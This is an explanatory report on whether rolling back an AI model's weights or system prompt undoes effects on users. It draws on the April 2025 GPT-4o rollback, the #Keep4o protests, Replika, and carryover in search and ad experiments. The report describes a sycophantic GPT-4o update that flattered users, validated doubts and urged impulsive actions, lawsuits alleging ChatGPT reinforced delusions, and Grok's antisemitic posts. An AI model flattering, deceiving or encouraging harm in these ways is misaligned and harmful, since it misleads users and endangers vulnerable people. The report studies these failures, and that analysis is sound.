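# Do rollbacks of AI model behavior undo the effects on users?

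## What a rollback restores and what it leaves

A behavioral rollback restores an earlier version of an AI model, or of its instructions, because a newer version behaved badly. Companies update their chatbots often, and testing sometimes misses ways an update makes them worse. A rollback can be quick. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT users from an overly flattering update of the model GPT-4o to the previous version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

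A rollback changes the software, but by then people have talked with the faulty version, made decisions, and perhaps changed their opinion of the product or of themselves. To tell whether a rollback also undoes these effects, we need to know which parts of a chatbot it replaces.

### What determines a chatbot's behavior

Most of a model's behavior comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT, engineers start from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The choice of signals and their relative importance shape the result, so changing the mix can shift a model's manner on every subject at once.

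The second ingredient is the system prompt, a text that the product places before each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps use one to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to outside developers who build on the same model. The system prompt alone can cause a fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed an outdated instruction, not the underlying model, for antisemitic remarks its chatbot Grok posted in July 2025. According to xAI, the instruction led Grok to mirror the tone of posts around it.

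Many chatbots also keep a memory of each user. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different answers.

A rollback restores the weights, the system prompt, or both, and it can do so exactly if someone kept the old copy. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested how much the copy matters by changing the system prompt of an AI agent that serves simulated airline customers, then undoing the change. Because such agents vary from run to run, they first ran the unchanged agent twice, and 95% of the test tasks had the same pass or fail outcome both times. Restoring the saved prompt also gave 95% agreement, so any remaining differences were within normal variation. They then hid the old prompt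 and had an optimizer write a correction from scratch. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75, 83 and 90% of tasks, while two runs of the unchanged agent matched on 98% in this comparison. Writing a new correction is therefore not equivalent to restoring the old copy, even if it aims at the same behavior. Wang and Qi reason that switching back to stored weights should work as well as restoring a saved prompt, but they tested only prompt edits.

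### Stored state and finished actions

In the same experiment, between 24 and 28% of tasks ended differently under a changed prompt than under the original agent, compared with 8% from chance variation alone. Pooled, the changes altered about one task in six beyond chance variation. Restoring the original prompt does not change the answers that customers in those tasks had already received, and at a real airline, it would not reinstate a cancelled booking. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, makes the general point that restoring code neither reverses the actions a system has taken nor automatically restores its other state. Memories, search indexes, learned skills and files can all preserve an update's influence after the update has been removed.

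The relevant state for a chatbot is mostly memories and chat histories. ChatGPT stores saved memories apart from the conversations that produced them, so deleting a bad chat may leave the memory in place. On April 10, 2025, two weeks before the flattering version of GPT-4o arrived, ChatGPT also began to draw on all past conversations of its Plus and Pro subscribers, according to an update in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The version that OpenAI restored could therefore draw on what the flattering version had written. How much this mattered is unclear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts do not warrant it) in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

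*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that stored notes can carry a fault forward. The researchers tested personal agents, assistants that write notes about their user and load them again in later sessions. In a first chat, a scripted user made a claim, such as that throwing belongings away is never right. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three neutral questions in a fresh chat. Across sixteen models, the new answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of the runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of the others. Part of that gap may be selection, since an agent that readily accepts a claim is probably also more likely to save it. An intervention on one model suggests a smaller effect. Editing the stored note lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% in one software framework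 and from 37.9% to 31.6% in another. These modest reductions were still larger than those from correcting the agent in conversation. Newer models fail less often, but their failure rate is still more than twice as high when they have saved the claim.

In all these runs, the model that wrote the notes also read them. After a rollback, the earlier version would read notes written by the faulty one, which Mao and colleagues did not test. The closest experiment involves ongoing conversations. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model conduct a dialogue up to the last turn and another finish it. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the second model's success rate changed by −8 to +13 percentage points compared with when it conducted the whole dialogue itself. On a test of questions about a passage,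 the second model sometimes stuck to the first model's answers even though the passage was still in its input. Switching between GPT-5 variants changed almost nothing on that test. This suggests that switching between successive versions of one model might also have little effect, but unlike the two versions in a rollback, the GPT-5 variants did not differ by a behavioral fault.

To let developers restore memories as well, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a recovery package that holds the old configuration, the versions of connected tools and, where an update changes persistent memory, a snapshot of that memory. Restoring the snapshot would also erase everything harmless or useful that the system had stored since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes the rollback of internal state,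 of half-finished workflows and of external effects such as payments, and finds a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. The survey counts publications, so commercial products may do better. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a strict standard, under which a rollback remains "scoped, not global" until caches, inherited components and downstream agents have also passed tests for leftover influence.

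### Trust, reliance and calibration

None of these measures reverses what has already happened to the user. A rollback doesn't undo a resignation that a flattering chatbot encouraged. Someone who came to believe a false claim may go on believing it, and someone who let the assistant do all the drafting may now draft more slowly without it. Users also form a mental model of what the system does well and where it fails, and they adapt their habits to it. A person who learned to end every request with "be harsh" because the chatbot praised everything may keep doing so after the rollback restores a version that doesn't need the instruction.

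Two changes in the user dominate the research, and everyday speech runs them together. Trust is an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes over the standard definition by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as acting on a system's output or handing it a task. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and interviews. One way to measure reliance is the "weight of advice", which compares a person's estimate before and after seeing the system's suggestion:

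weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

Trust and reliance can diverge because they have different causes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review, notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not rate highly. The alternative may be slow, embarrassing, or unavailable. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They considered human experts more competent but relied on them less. The study attributes this pattern to social factors, which favored AI even where expertise did not.

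*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant argued for the wrong answer in four consecutive conversations, and participants learned the right answer after each. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet in the fifth conversation 61% of them still ended up with the answer it argued for. The fifth question was the one each participant had been least sure about, and someone who is guessing loses little by following bad advice. Even so, their ratings alone would have been a poor guide to what they did next. After a rollback, users may therefore report trusting the product again without returning to their earlier behavior, or keep using it while still distrusting it.

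Whether more trust is better depends on the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs, a definition that *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) traces to research on automation. Too much trust is called overtrust, and too little is called undertrust. The corresponding behaviors are over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

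A user's trust is calibrated when it matches the assistant's accuracy, and a rollback changes only the accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, drops to 60% after an update, and returns to 90% with the rollback. A user who noticed the drop and lowered their trust to match will trust the restored version too little. A user who missed the drop and expected 90% throughout trusted the faulty version too much, but is well calibrated again after the rollback. The rollback may therefore miscalibrate the users who responded most sensibly to the fault.

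### Defining the residual effect

Call the period in which a user dealt with the faulty version, together with how much they used it, the exposure. For any outcome that one can measure, such as trust, reliance or a test of skill, the residual effect at time t after the rollback is

R(t) = average outcome of exposed users at time t − average outcome of never-exposed users at time t

where the two groups are otherwise comparable. The rollback has fully undone the effects on users when R(t) = 0 for every outcome that matters. R(t) can shrink over the weeks, hold steady, or grow, so a single measurement the day after says little about the following month. Nor does a value other than zero always mean harm: exposed users who check more facts than before have a residual effect that many people would welcome.

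Comparing exposed users only with their own earlier selves, without the second group, can mislead. In an invented example, the outcome is the share of an assistant's suggestions that people accept without checking.

| | Week before the faulty update | Four weeks after the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed users | 40% | 52% |
| Never-exposed users | 40% | 49% |

Unchecked acceptance rose by 12 points among the exposed users. It also rose by 9 points among people who never encountered the faulty version, perhaps because the assistant had spread to more workplaces or because colleagues had begun to use it. The residual effect, R(t), is therefore 3 points, whereas a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 12 to the faulty version. Such a comparison can also hide an effect. If the exposed users had returned to 40%, they would have looked fully recovered, but R(t) would have been −9 points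 because the episode would have kept their unchecked acceptance from rising as it did among everyone else.

Comparable groups of exposed and unexposed users are hard to find. People who talked a great deal with the faulty version were probably heavy users before it, and would differ from light users even if the version had no fault. Random assignment removes this problem. Companies that first release an update to a random share of users get comparable groups with almost no extra work, and some have kept measuring both groups after switching a change off. When an update reaches everyone within a day or two, the only unexposed users are those who happened not to use the model before the rollback.

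An average near zero can also hide changes in individual outcomes. In Wang and Qi's software experiment, live prompt changes turned 18 tasks from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average success rate barely moved. Flattery could similarly win some people over and put others off. Failing to detect a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none, especially in a small study. To conclude that the saved prompt had restored the agent, Wang and Qi set a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction and showed statistically that the remaining difference lay within it. A claim that users have recovered needs a similar margin, which requires deciding how large an effect on trust or belief can remain and still be ignored.

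### Removal, replacement and restoration

Studies of what happens after people use a bad AI system often mix situations that place different demands on the user. For example, programmers might work for a month with a coding assistant that writes careless code because of an update. An experimenter could then take the assistant away and have them program alone, which is called removal. Removal shows what has changed in the programmers themselves, such as lost skill or a mistaken belief about how some function works. It can't directly show whether they would still accept an assistant's code unread, because they have no assistant.

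The experimenter could instead give participants a different assistant. Their behavior after this replacement would mix what they carried over from the old system with their first impression of the new one, which has its own name, manner and error rate. A repaired successor also counts as a replacement, as does a new instruction that a developer writes to counter the bad behavior while the faulty weights stay in service. Wang and Qi's regenerated undos are a reason not to treat such a patch as equivalent to the old version.

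Only restoration, in which the programmers get back the version they had before the update, is a rollback. Their old mental model fits again, which could speed their return. But the product has the same name as the version that worked badly, and unless the company announces the change, they may not know that anything has been repaired. Neither influence is present in the same form when an assistant is removed or replaced with an unfamiliar one. A finding from removal can therefore overstate or understate the effects that remain after a rollback. Programmers tested without an assistant might show a loss of skill that nobody would notice after a rollback, because the restored assistant would still be doing the work. The same test would not show that they had stopped checking the assistant's work.

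## Deployed systems: the reversals of GPT-4o and Replika

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is unusually well documented. The company published a day-by-day account, journalists interviewed the staff involved, and people who believe ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have sued. Most of the detail is about the model rather than its users, and much of the evidence about users concerns other versions of GPT-4o or OpenAI's later decision to remove the model.

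### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that on Tuesday free users had the earlier version back while paying subscribers were still waiting for it.

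Exposure therefore lasted four or five days for most people. For the last day or two, they were using the faulty weights with a corrective instruction added, because the earlier version had not yet been restored. Paying subscribers waited longest for the rollback, and they were also the users whose ChatGPT had just begun to draw on all their past conversations. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

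The flattery could be absurd. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) includes an example from Reddit in which a user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick", and the model called the idea genius and encouraged the user to put $30,000 into it. Such exchanges became jokes, and anyone who saw them had good reason to distrust the chatbot's praise. But OpenAI found that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone who asked about a quarrel with their sister would have had a harder time recognizing that the model was just agreeing with them.

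OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. Engineers had wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and one of their changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In the same review, OpenAI said that memory can make sycophancy worse.

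None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy directly, which it has since promised to fix. The automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the update did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got it early. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in this test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI gave these results more weight than its testers' concerns.

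The A/B test suggests that not all users experienced the update as a fault and the rollback as a relief. The complaints came from the users Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal. Others probably enjoyed the update or never noticed it. Those who enjoyed it had no reason to trust ChatGPT less, and the rollback took away something they liked. Users who felt patronized, however, may have remained suspicious of praise from the restored version. These two reactions could cancel out in an average across users.

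The test also gave OpenAI comparable groups of users with and without the update, until everyone received it. After that, the groups differed only in how long they had been exposed to it, but comparing them could still have shown whether longer exposure left a larger effect. Neither of OpenAI's two posts on the incident reports a follow-up of the people who had used the update.

### The restored version

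OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known inside the company as GG, dated from late March and also had a problem with flattery. After the April update failed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

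When the exposure ended therefore depends on whether we mean exposure to the April update or to sycophancy in general. The update was gone by about April 29, but users continued to encounter weaker sycophancy after that, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 7. Someone who used ChatGPT every day from late March to August 7 would have used the withdrawn update on only 3 or 4% of those days.

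This would complicate any measurement of the residual effect. Suppose a survey in June 2025 had found users of the April update more dependent on ChatGPT's approval than comparable people who had not used ChatGPT that week. The difference might have been a lasting effect of four days of strong flattery, or the current effect of a chatbot that still flattered them. Researchers could have separated the two only if the restored version had not flattered users.

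### Reports and lawsuits alleging lasting harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The effects ended within hours for some people and lasted weeks or months for others.

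The timing makes it hard to blame the withdrawn update for many of these crises. Altman and other executives began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. After the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That weakness is separate from the one it had found in the April update, so rolling back the update would not necessarily have fixed it.

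The lawsuits make stronger claims about cause, but a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. In a suit filed in November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's review of such cases. That upgrade was the move to GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI first released in May 2024 and updated repeatedly. A California court brought similar claims together, and its order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists this suit.

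National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the coordinated proceeding. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says the suits arise from GPT-4o and that the court found they share questions of law and fact. That finding justifies handling the cases together but does not settle whether the claims are true.

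Some complaints do allege a lasting effect. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Their lawyers describe them as recovering but with "significant scars that may never heal". A third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after what his father describes as three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law does not specify in its announcement which version of ChatGPT any of the three used.

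*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in the same week. Many of their accusations resemble claims that the states had recently settled with Meta over its social media products. These suits also cover much more than the April update.

Dated chat logs could narrow down the cause. If a user's delusion first appears in a conversation from early April, the update did not start it, though it may have made it worse. The logs cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will have a mental health crisis in any given month for other reasons, and some will be talking to a chatbot when it begins. Reporters and lawyers look for people who came to harm, so their cases leave out people who had similar conversations and were unharmed. A controlled trial can provide that comparison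 group, but not for harms this severe.

OpenAI has published estimates of how common such problems are. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people by the same conversion. These figures do not show whether ChatGPT contributed to the signs or whether the affected people had used the April update. To check whether the rollback undid effects on users, OpenAI would have had to break the figures down by use in late April and follow the same people over time.

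### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

In August 2025, OpenAI reversed another change to ChatGPT because users wanted an older model back. On August 7, GPT-5 became the default, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

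Many users nevertheless found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Users got GPT-4o back, but the service was not quite the same. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Users who had returned to GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be switched to another model in the conversations where they most wanted GPT-4o.

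OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13. Four days later, it also withdrew the version that gave outside developers the ChatGPT model's recent behavior. According to Wu, the newest fixed copy still available to developers in August 2026 dated from November 2024. A person who missed the GPT-4o of 2025 could no longer get it back, even by paying for developer access.

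The April rollback removed a fault that the update had added. In August, by contrast, the users who protested objected to the update because it took away a model they had come to depend on. Restoring GPT-4o gave them back what they missed, so the August reversal tests whether a quick restoration also repairs the distress and distrust that a disliked change has caused.

### The #Keep4o posts

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first days of the protest. Two researchers read and coded 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both.

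The posts about work describe habits that users had built around one model. They had learned its quirks, found prompts that suited it and organized their work around its output. One person called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and its sudden disappearance a huge blow. Quickly restoring the model can repair much of this damage because the old prompts work again, although users still lose the days in between. Likewise, habits that users had formed over a year with GPT-4o probably survived the four days of flattery before the April rollback, and the restored version suited those habits again.

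The posts about attachment are harder to interpret. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others described grief or said goodbye to a friend. For such users, a better model is no substitute, and restoration may be the only remedy. But people write posts for an audience, and Lai cautions that they may exaggerate grief or outrage for effect. The posts show that some users said the change hurt them, but they do not measure how badly or for how long.

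Lai also examined why personal complaints turned into a collective protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The gap came mainly from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also made claims about rights. Expressions of grief were not reliably more common in posts about lost choice. With so few posts and no experiment, this is only weak evidence that people resent having a model changed without their consent, apart from missing the model itself. A rollback is also a change imposed by the company, so it could provoke the same resentment in users who liked the withdrawn version.

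Wu covered a much longer period, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 through March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by theme, by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o and by what they demanded. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason, and a post could count toward two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
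|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its manner and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

As in Lai's sample, relationships came up more often than work. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. About 21% objected to interventions in the model's behavior, a category that includes switching sensitive conversations to other models. Only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

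These demands suggest that a reversal can affect trust in the model and trust in the company differently. A user may trust the restored model as before but still distrust the company, because restoring the model doesn't change the fact that the company has shown it can take it away. During the August removal, one user warned Altman that the decision was a great way to lose users' trust forever. OpenAI's response and users' trust in it was also the most common theme Wu identified, at 15% of the classified posts. After a rollback of a faulty update, users might similarly trust the old version again but worry about the next release.

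The protest continued after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Wu found posts on 241 of the study's 243 days, and the highest peak came around the model's retirement in February 2026, not its first removal in August. The later posts may reflect new grievances rather than lasting effects of the August removal, because OpenAI had since switched models during sensitive conversations and then announced the retirement. Without similar users who experienced only the August removal, we cannot tell how long its effects would have lasted.

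After the retirement, the number of posts gradually fell. Some users had probably adapted to another model. About 2% of all classified posts discussed alternatives such as other services or developer access. Other users may have stopped protesting without feeling better. Wu's data end less than seven weeks after the retirement, too early to observe long-term adaptation.

Neither study can show how common these reactions were. People indifferent to the change had no reason to post under #Keep4o, and the accounts in Wu's sample wrote almost ten posts each on average. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the sample contains roughly one account for every 128,000 users. That ratio understates the discontent because unhappy users could complain elsewhere or say nothing, but the posts don't show by how much. The percentages in the table therefore describe only the protest,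 not ChatGPT's users as a whole.

Wu's classification is also provisional. The main check so far covers only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement among five models and one human coder ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is enough to trust the broad pattern, but not small differences between categories.

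One piece of evidence suggests that dissatisfaction extended beyond the people who posted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Turley told OpenAI's employees that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had usage data on everyone, so its concern is informative, though Turley was also worried about competitors. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Users could then choose among personalities, including a "friendly" one. Removing behavior that OpenAI considered risky had created pressure to bring some of it back.

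### Replika and the speed of attachment

Replika, an app in which people create AI companions, went through a similar conflict two years earlier. Before that, users had reacted badly when the app started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI when Replika used its technology, recalled distraught users writing that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

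In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay. Ciriello and colleagues, whose case study Lai summarizes, found that users saw the removal as equivalent to their companion's death. Users expressed grief and betrayal, and treated the change as a moral wrong rather than an ordinary product update. The app and the companion's name remained, so a change in behavior was enough to make the companion seem gone to these users.

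In March 2023, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1 of that year, but not for newer users. People who joined in the last days of January were probably much like those who joined in the first days of February, so following both groups could have given a rough estimate of how the restoration affected users. The estimate would have applied only to people with a few days' experience of the app, however, and not to those who had spent years with a companion.

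The shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app, gives clearer evidence of what happens when nothing is restored. In a study that Lai also discusses, Banks found that people coped differently depending on what they thought their companion was. Those who saw it as portable tried to recreate its persona on another service, while those who felt it was bound to the app grieved as if it had died irrevocably. Lai argues that #Keep4o users mostly thought of GPT-4o in the second way, which would explain why they demanded the model back and seldom wrote about moving elsewhere.

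How far these reactions apply to the April rollback depends partly on how quickly users form such bonds. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it, so users had more than a year to grow attached. Wu cites a twelve-week study of 25 Replika users by Skjuve and colleagues, in which relationships generally developed gradually, though the pace varied a lot between people. That suggests few users would have formed a deep bond with the flattering update in four days. Banks, however, argues that deep attachment can form quickly when people confide in a companion and build a shared history with it. Many ChatGPT users already had such a history when the April update arrived, so the update may have strengthened existing bonds rather than created new ones.

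Other effects do not require an attachment to the chatbot. A person could have followed its advice to put $30,000 into a bad business idea after a single conversation, and the rollback would not have recovered the money.

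## Product experiments that kept measuring after the change was switched off

OpenAI reported no follow-up of the April update's users, but search and social media companies have done such follow-ups for more than a decade, after testing changes to search results and advertising. Some of these experiments closely resemble a rollback, since users get back the product they had before. Researchers can then compare these users with people who never lost it.

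### How a post-period works

While an A/B test runs, the difference between the two randomly assigned groups combines the direct effect of the change with the effect of what users have learned. If the change makes search results worse, people click less because fewer results are worth clicking, and they may also learn to search elsewhere. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why they could not separate the two effects at Google by statistical modeling. The direct effect shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even a small shift can be larger than the learned effect.

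After an A/B test ends, Google gives both groups the same product and keeps measuring them. The change no longer has a direct effect, so any gap between the groups in this post-period comes from their different histories or from chance. The gap is an estimate of the residual effect. Google also measures both groups in a pre-period, before the change, to check that they started out alike.

Suppose a chatbot company assigns 100,000 users to a faulty update, leaves another 100,000 on the old version, and counts how many sessions each user has per week. The numbers are invented:

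| Stage | Group given the faulty update | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-period: both groups on the old version | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Last week of the faulty update | 4.3 | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| Post-period, week 1: both on the old version | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Post-period, week 4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |

Restoring the old version immediately cuts the gap from 0.7 sessions to 0.2 by removing the direct effect. The remaining 0.2 is learned behavior, and half of it has faded by the fourth week. Experimenters call this remaining effect carryover, and the time it takes to fade is called washout. They sometimes report carryover as a share of the effect during treatment, as *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) does for an online ad campaign. In the invented example, that share is 29% in the first week and 14% in the fourth.

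A post-period can measure learning only after the treatment ends, which at Google could take months. To measure it during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues added another group. Each day they chose a new random set of users who had almost always had the old version and showed them the change for that day only. These users saw the same product as the long-exposed group, so a difference in behavior again reflected experience. The comparison shows how much exposure it takes to change people's behavior, which matters when a company withdraws an update after four days.

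### Carryover at Bing

Microsoft's researchers discovered carryover because it was distorting the results of their experiments. Bing sorted users into fixed groups, or buckets, and reused them across experiments. In one experiment, measures unrelated to the change moved sharply, and many of these effects disappeared when the team reran it on a larger sample. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that users had carried the effects over from an earlier test.

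In the first of two examples of how long such effects can last, the team compared the groups of users for 7 days before the change, ran the experiment for 47 days, then switched it off and tracked the same users for more than three weeks. The team measured sessions per user, which Bing treated as a key sign of satisfaction because satisfied people come back more often. A gap between the groups remained after the experiment ended and seemed to disappear in about the third week.

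The second example is closer to a faulty model update. A bug gave the users in an experiment what Kohavi and colleagues call "a really bad experience". Three months later, those users still had not fully returned to their earlier level, although they had the same working version of Bing as everyone else.

Kohavi and colleagues do not describe the bug or explain why its effect lasted so long. Some people may have switched to another search engine and stayed out of habit, with little occasion to discover that Bing was working properly again. A chatbot user who switches to a competitor after a bad update is in the same position. But OpenAI announced its rollback publicly, which might bring some people back sooner than a silent repair would.

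Two cases are too few to show how long carryover usually lasts. They come from a paper about puzzling results, and its authors chose them because the duration surprised them, so most carryover at Bing was probably shorter. But "died out" may only mean that the gap had become too small to detect. For sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment longer does not narrow the margin of error around a percentage effect, because differences between users grow about as fast as the data accumulate. To rule out a small lasting gap, a company would therefore need more users in each group.

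Microsoft dealt with carryover by randomly reassigning users before each experiment, which spreads any lingering effects evenly across both groups. This protects the next experiment's results but doesn't help the users who had the bad experience.

### Learning to ignore ads

Google's experiments show that users who have seen many poor ads learn to be less inclined to look at or click on later ones, which researchers call ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect, called ads sightedness. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that both effects depend on the quality of the ads a person has already seen or clicked, judged by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it linked to.

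Hohnhold and colleagues followed groups of users through ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In each group, the willingness to click drifted toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The same type of curve fitted all ten reasonably well:

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

All groups had the same learning rate k, but the final change differed between them. Treatments usually lasted about three months. For example, if users needed 30 days to complete half of their learning, they would have completed 88% of it after 90 days but only 9% after four days. If people learned about a chatbot's flattery this gradually, the April update would have had little time to change them.

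They might not, for two reasons. The curves are averages over large groups, and an average can change smoothly even if individuals change their minds abruptly on different days. A mediocre ad is also a minor annoyance that builds up with repetition, whereas one disastrous piece of advice from a chatbot could be enough to put someone off. The users who encountered Bing's bug may have reacted more in that way.

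Hohnhold and colleagues do not report how fast the learning faded once a treatment ended, but other advertising experiments give some idea. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analyzed 432 campaigns on Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites. While the campaigns ran, they raised visits to the advertiser's site by a median of 17%. Most still had a modest positive carryover four weeks after they ended. On average, the carryover added 6% to the in-campaign lift in visitors and 16% to the lift in visits, so most of the ads' effect came while the campaigns were running.

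LinkedIn's results were similar. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) tested minimum gaps of three to nine posts between ads in the feed, with about a million members at each setting. They used Google's method of comparing long-exposed users with newcomers. More ads made members less likely to click over time, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate effect. In a case like this, restoring the old setting would remove most of the difference on the first day.

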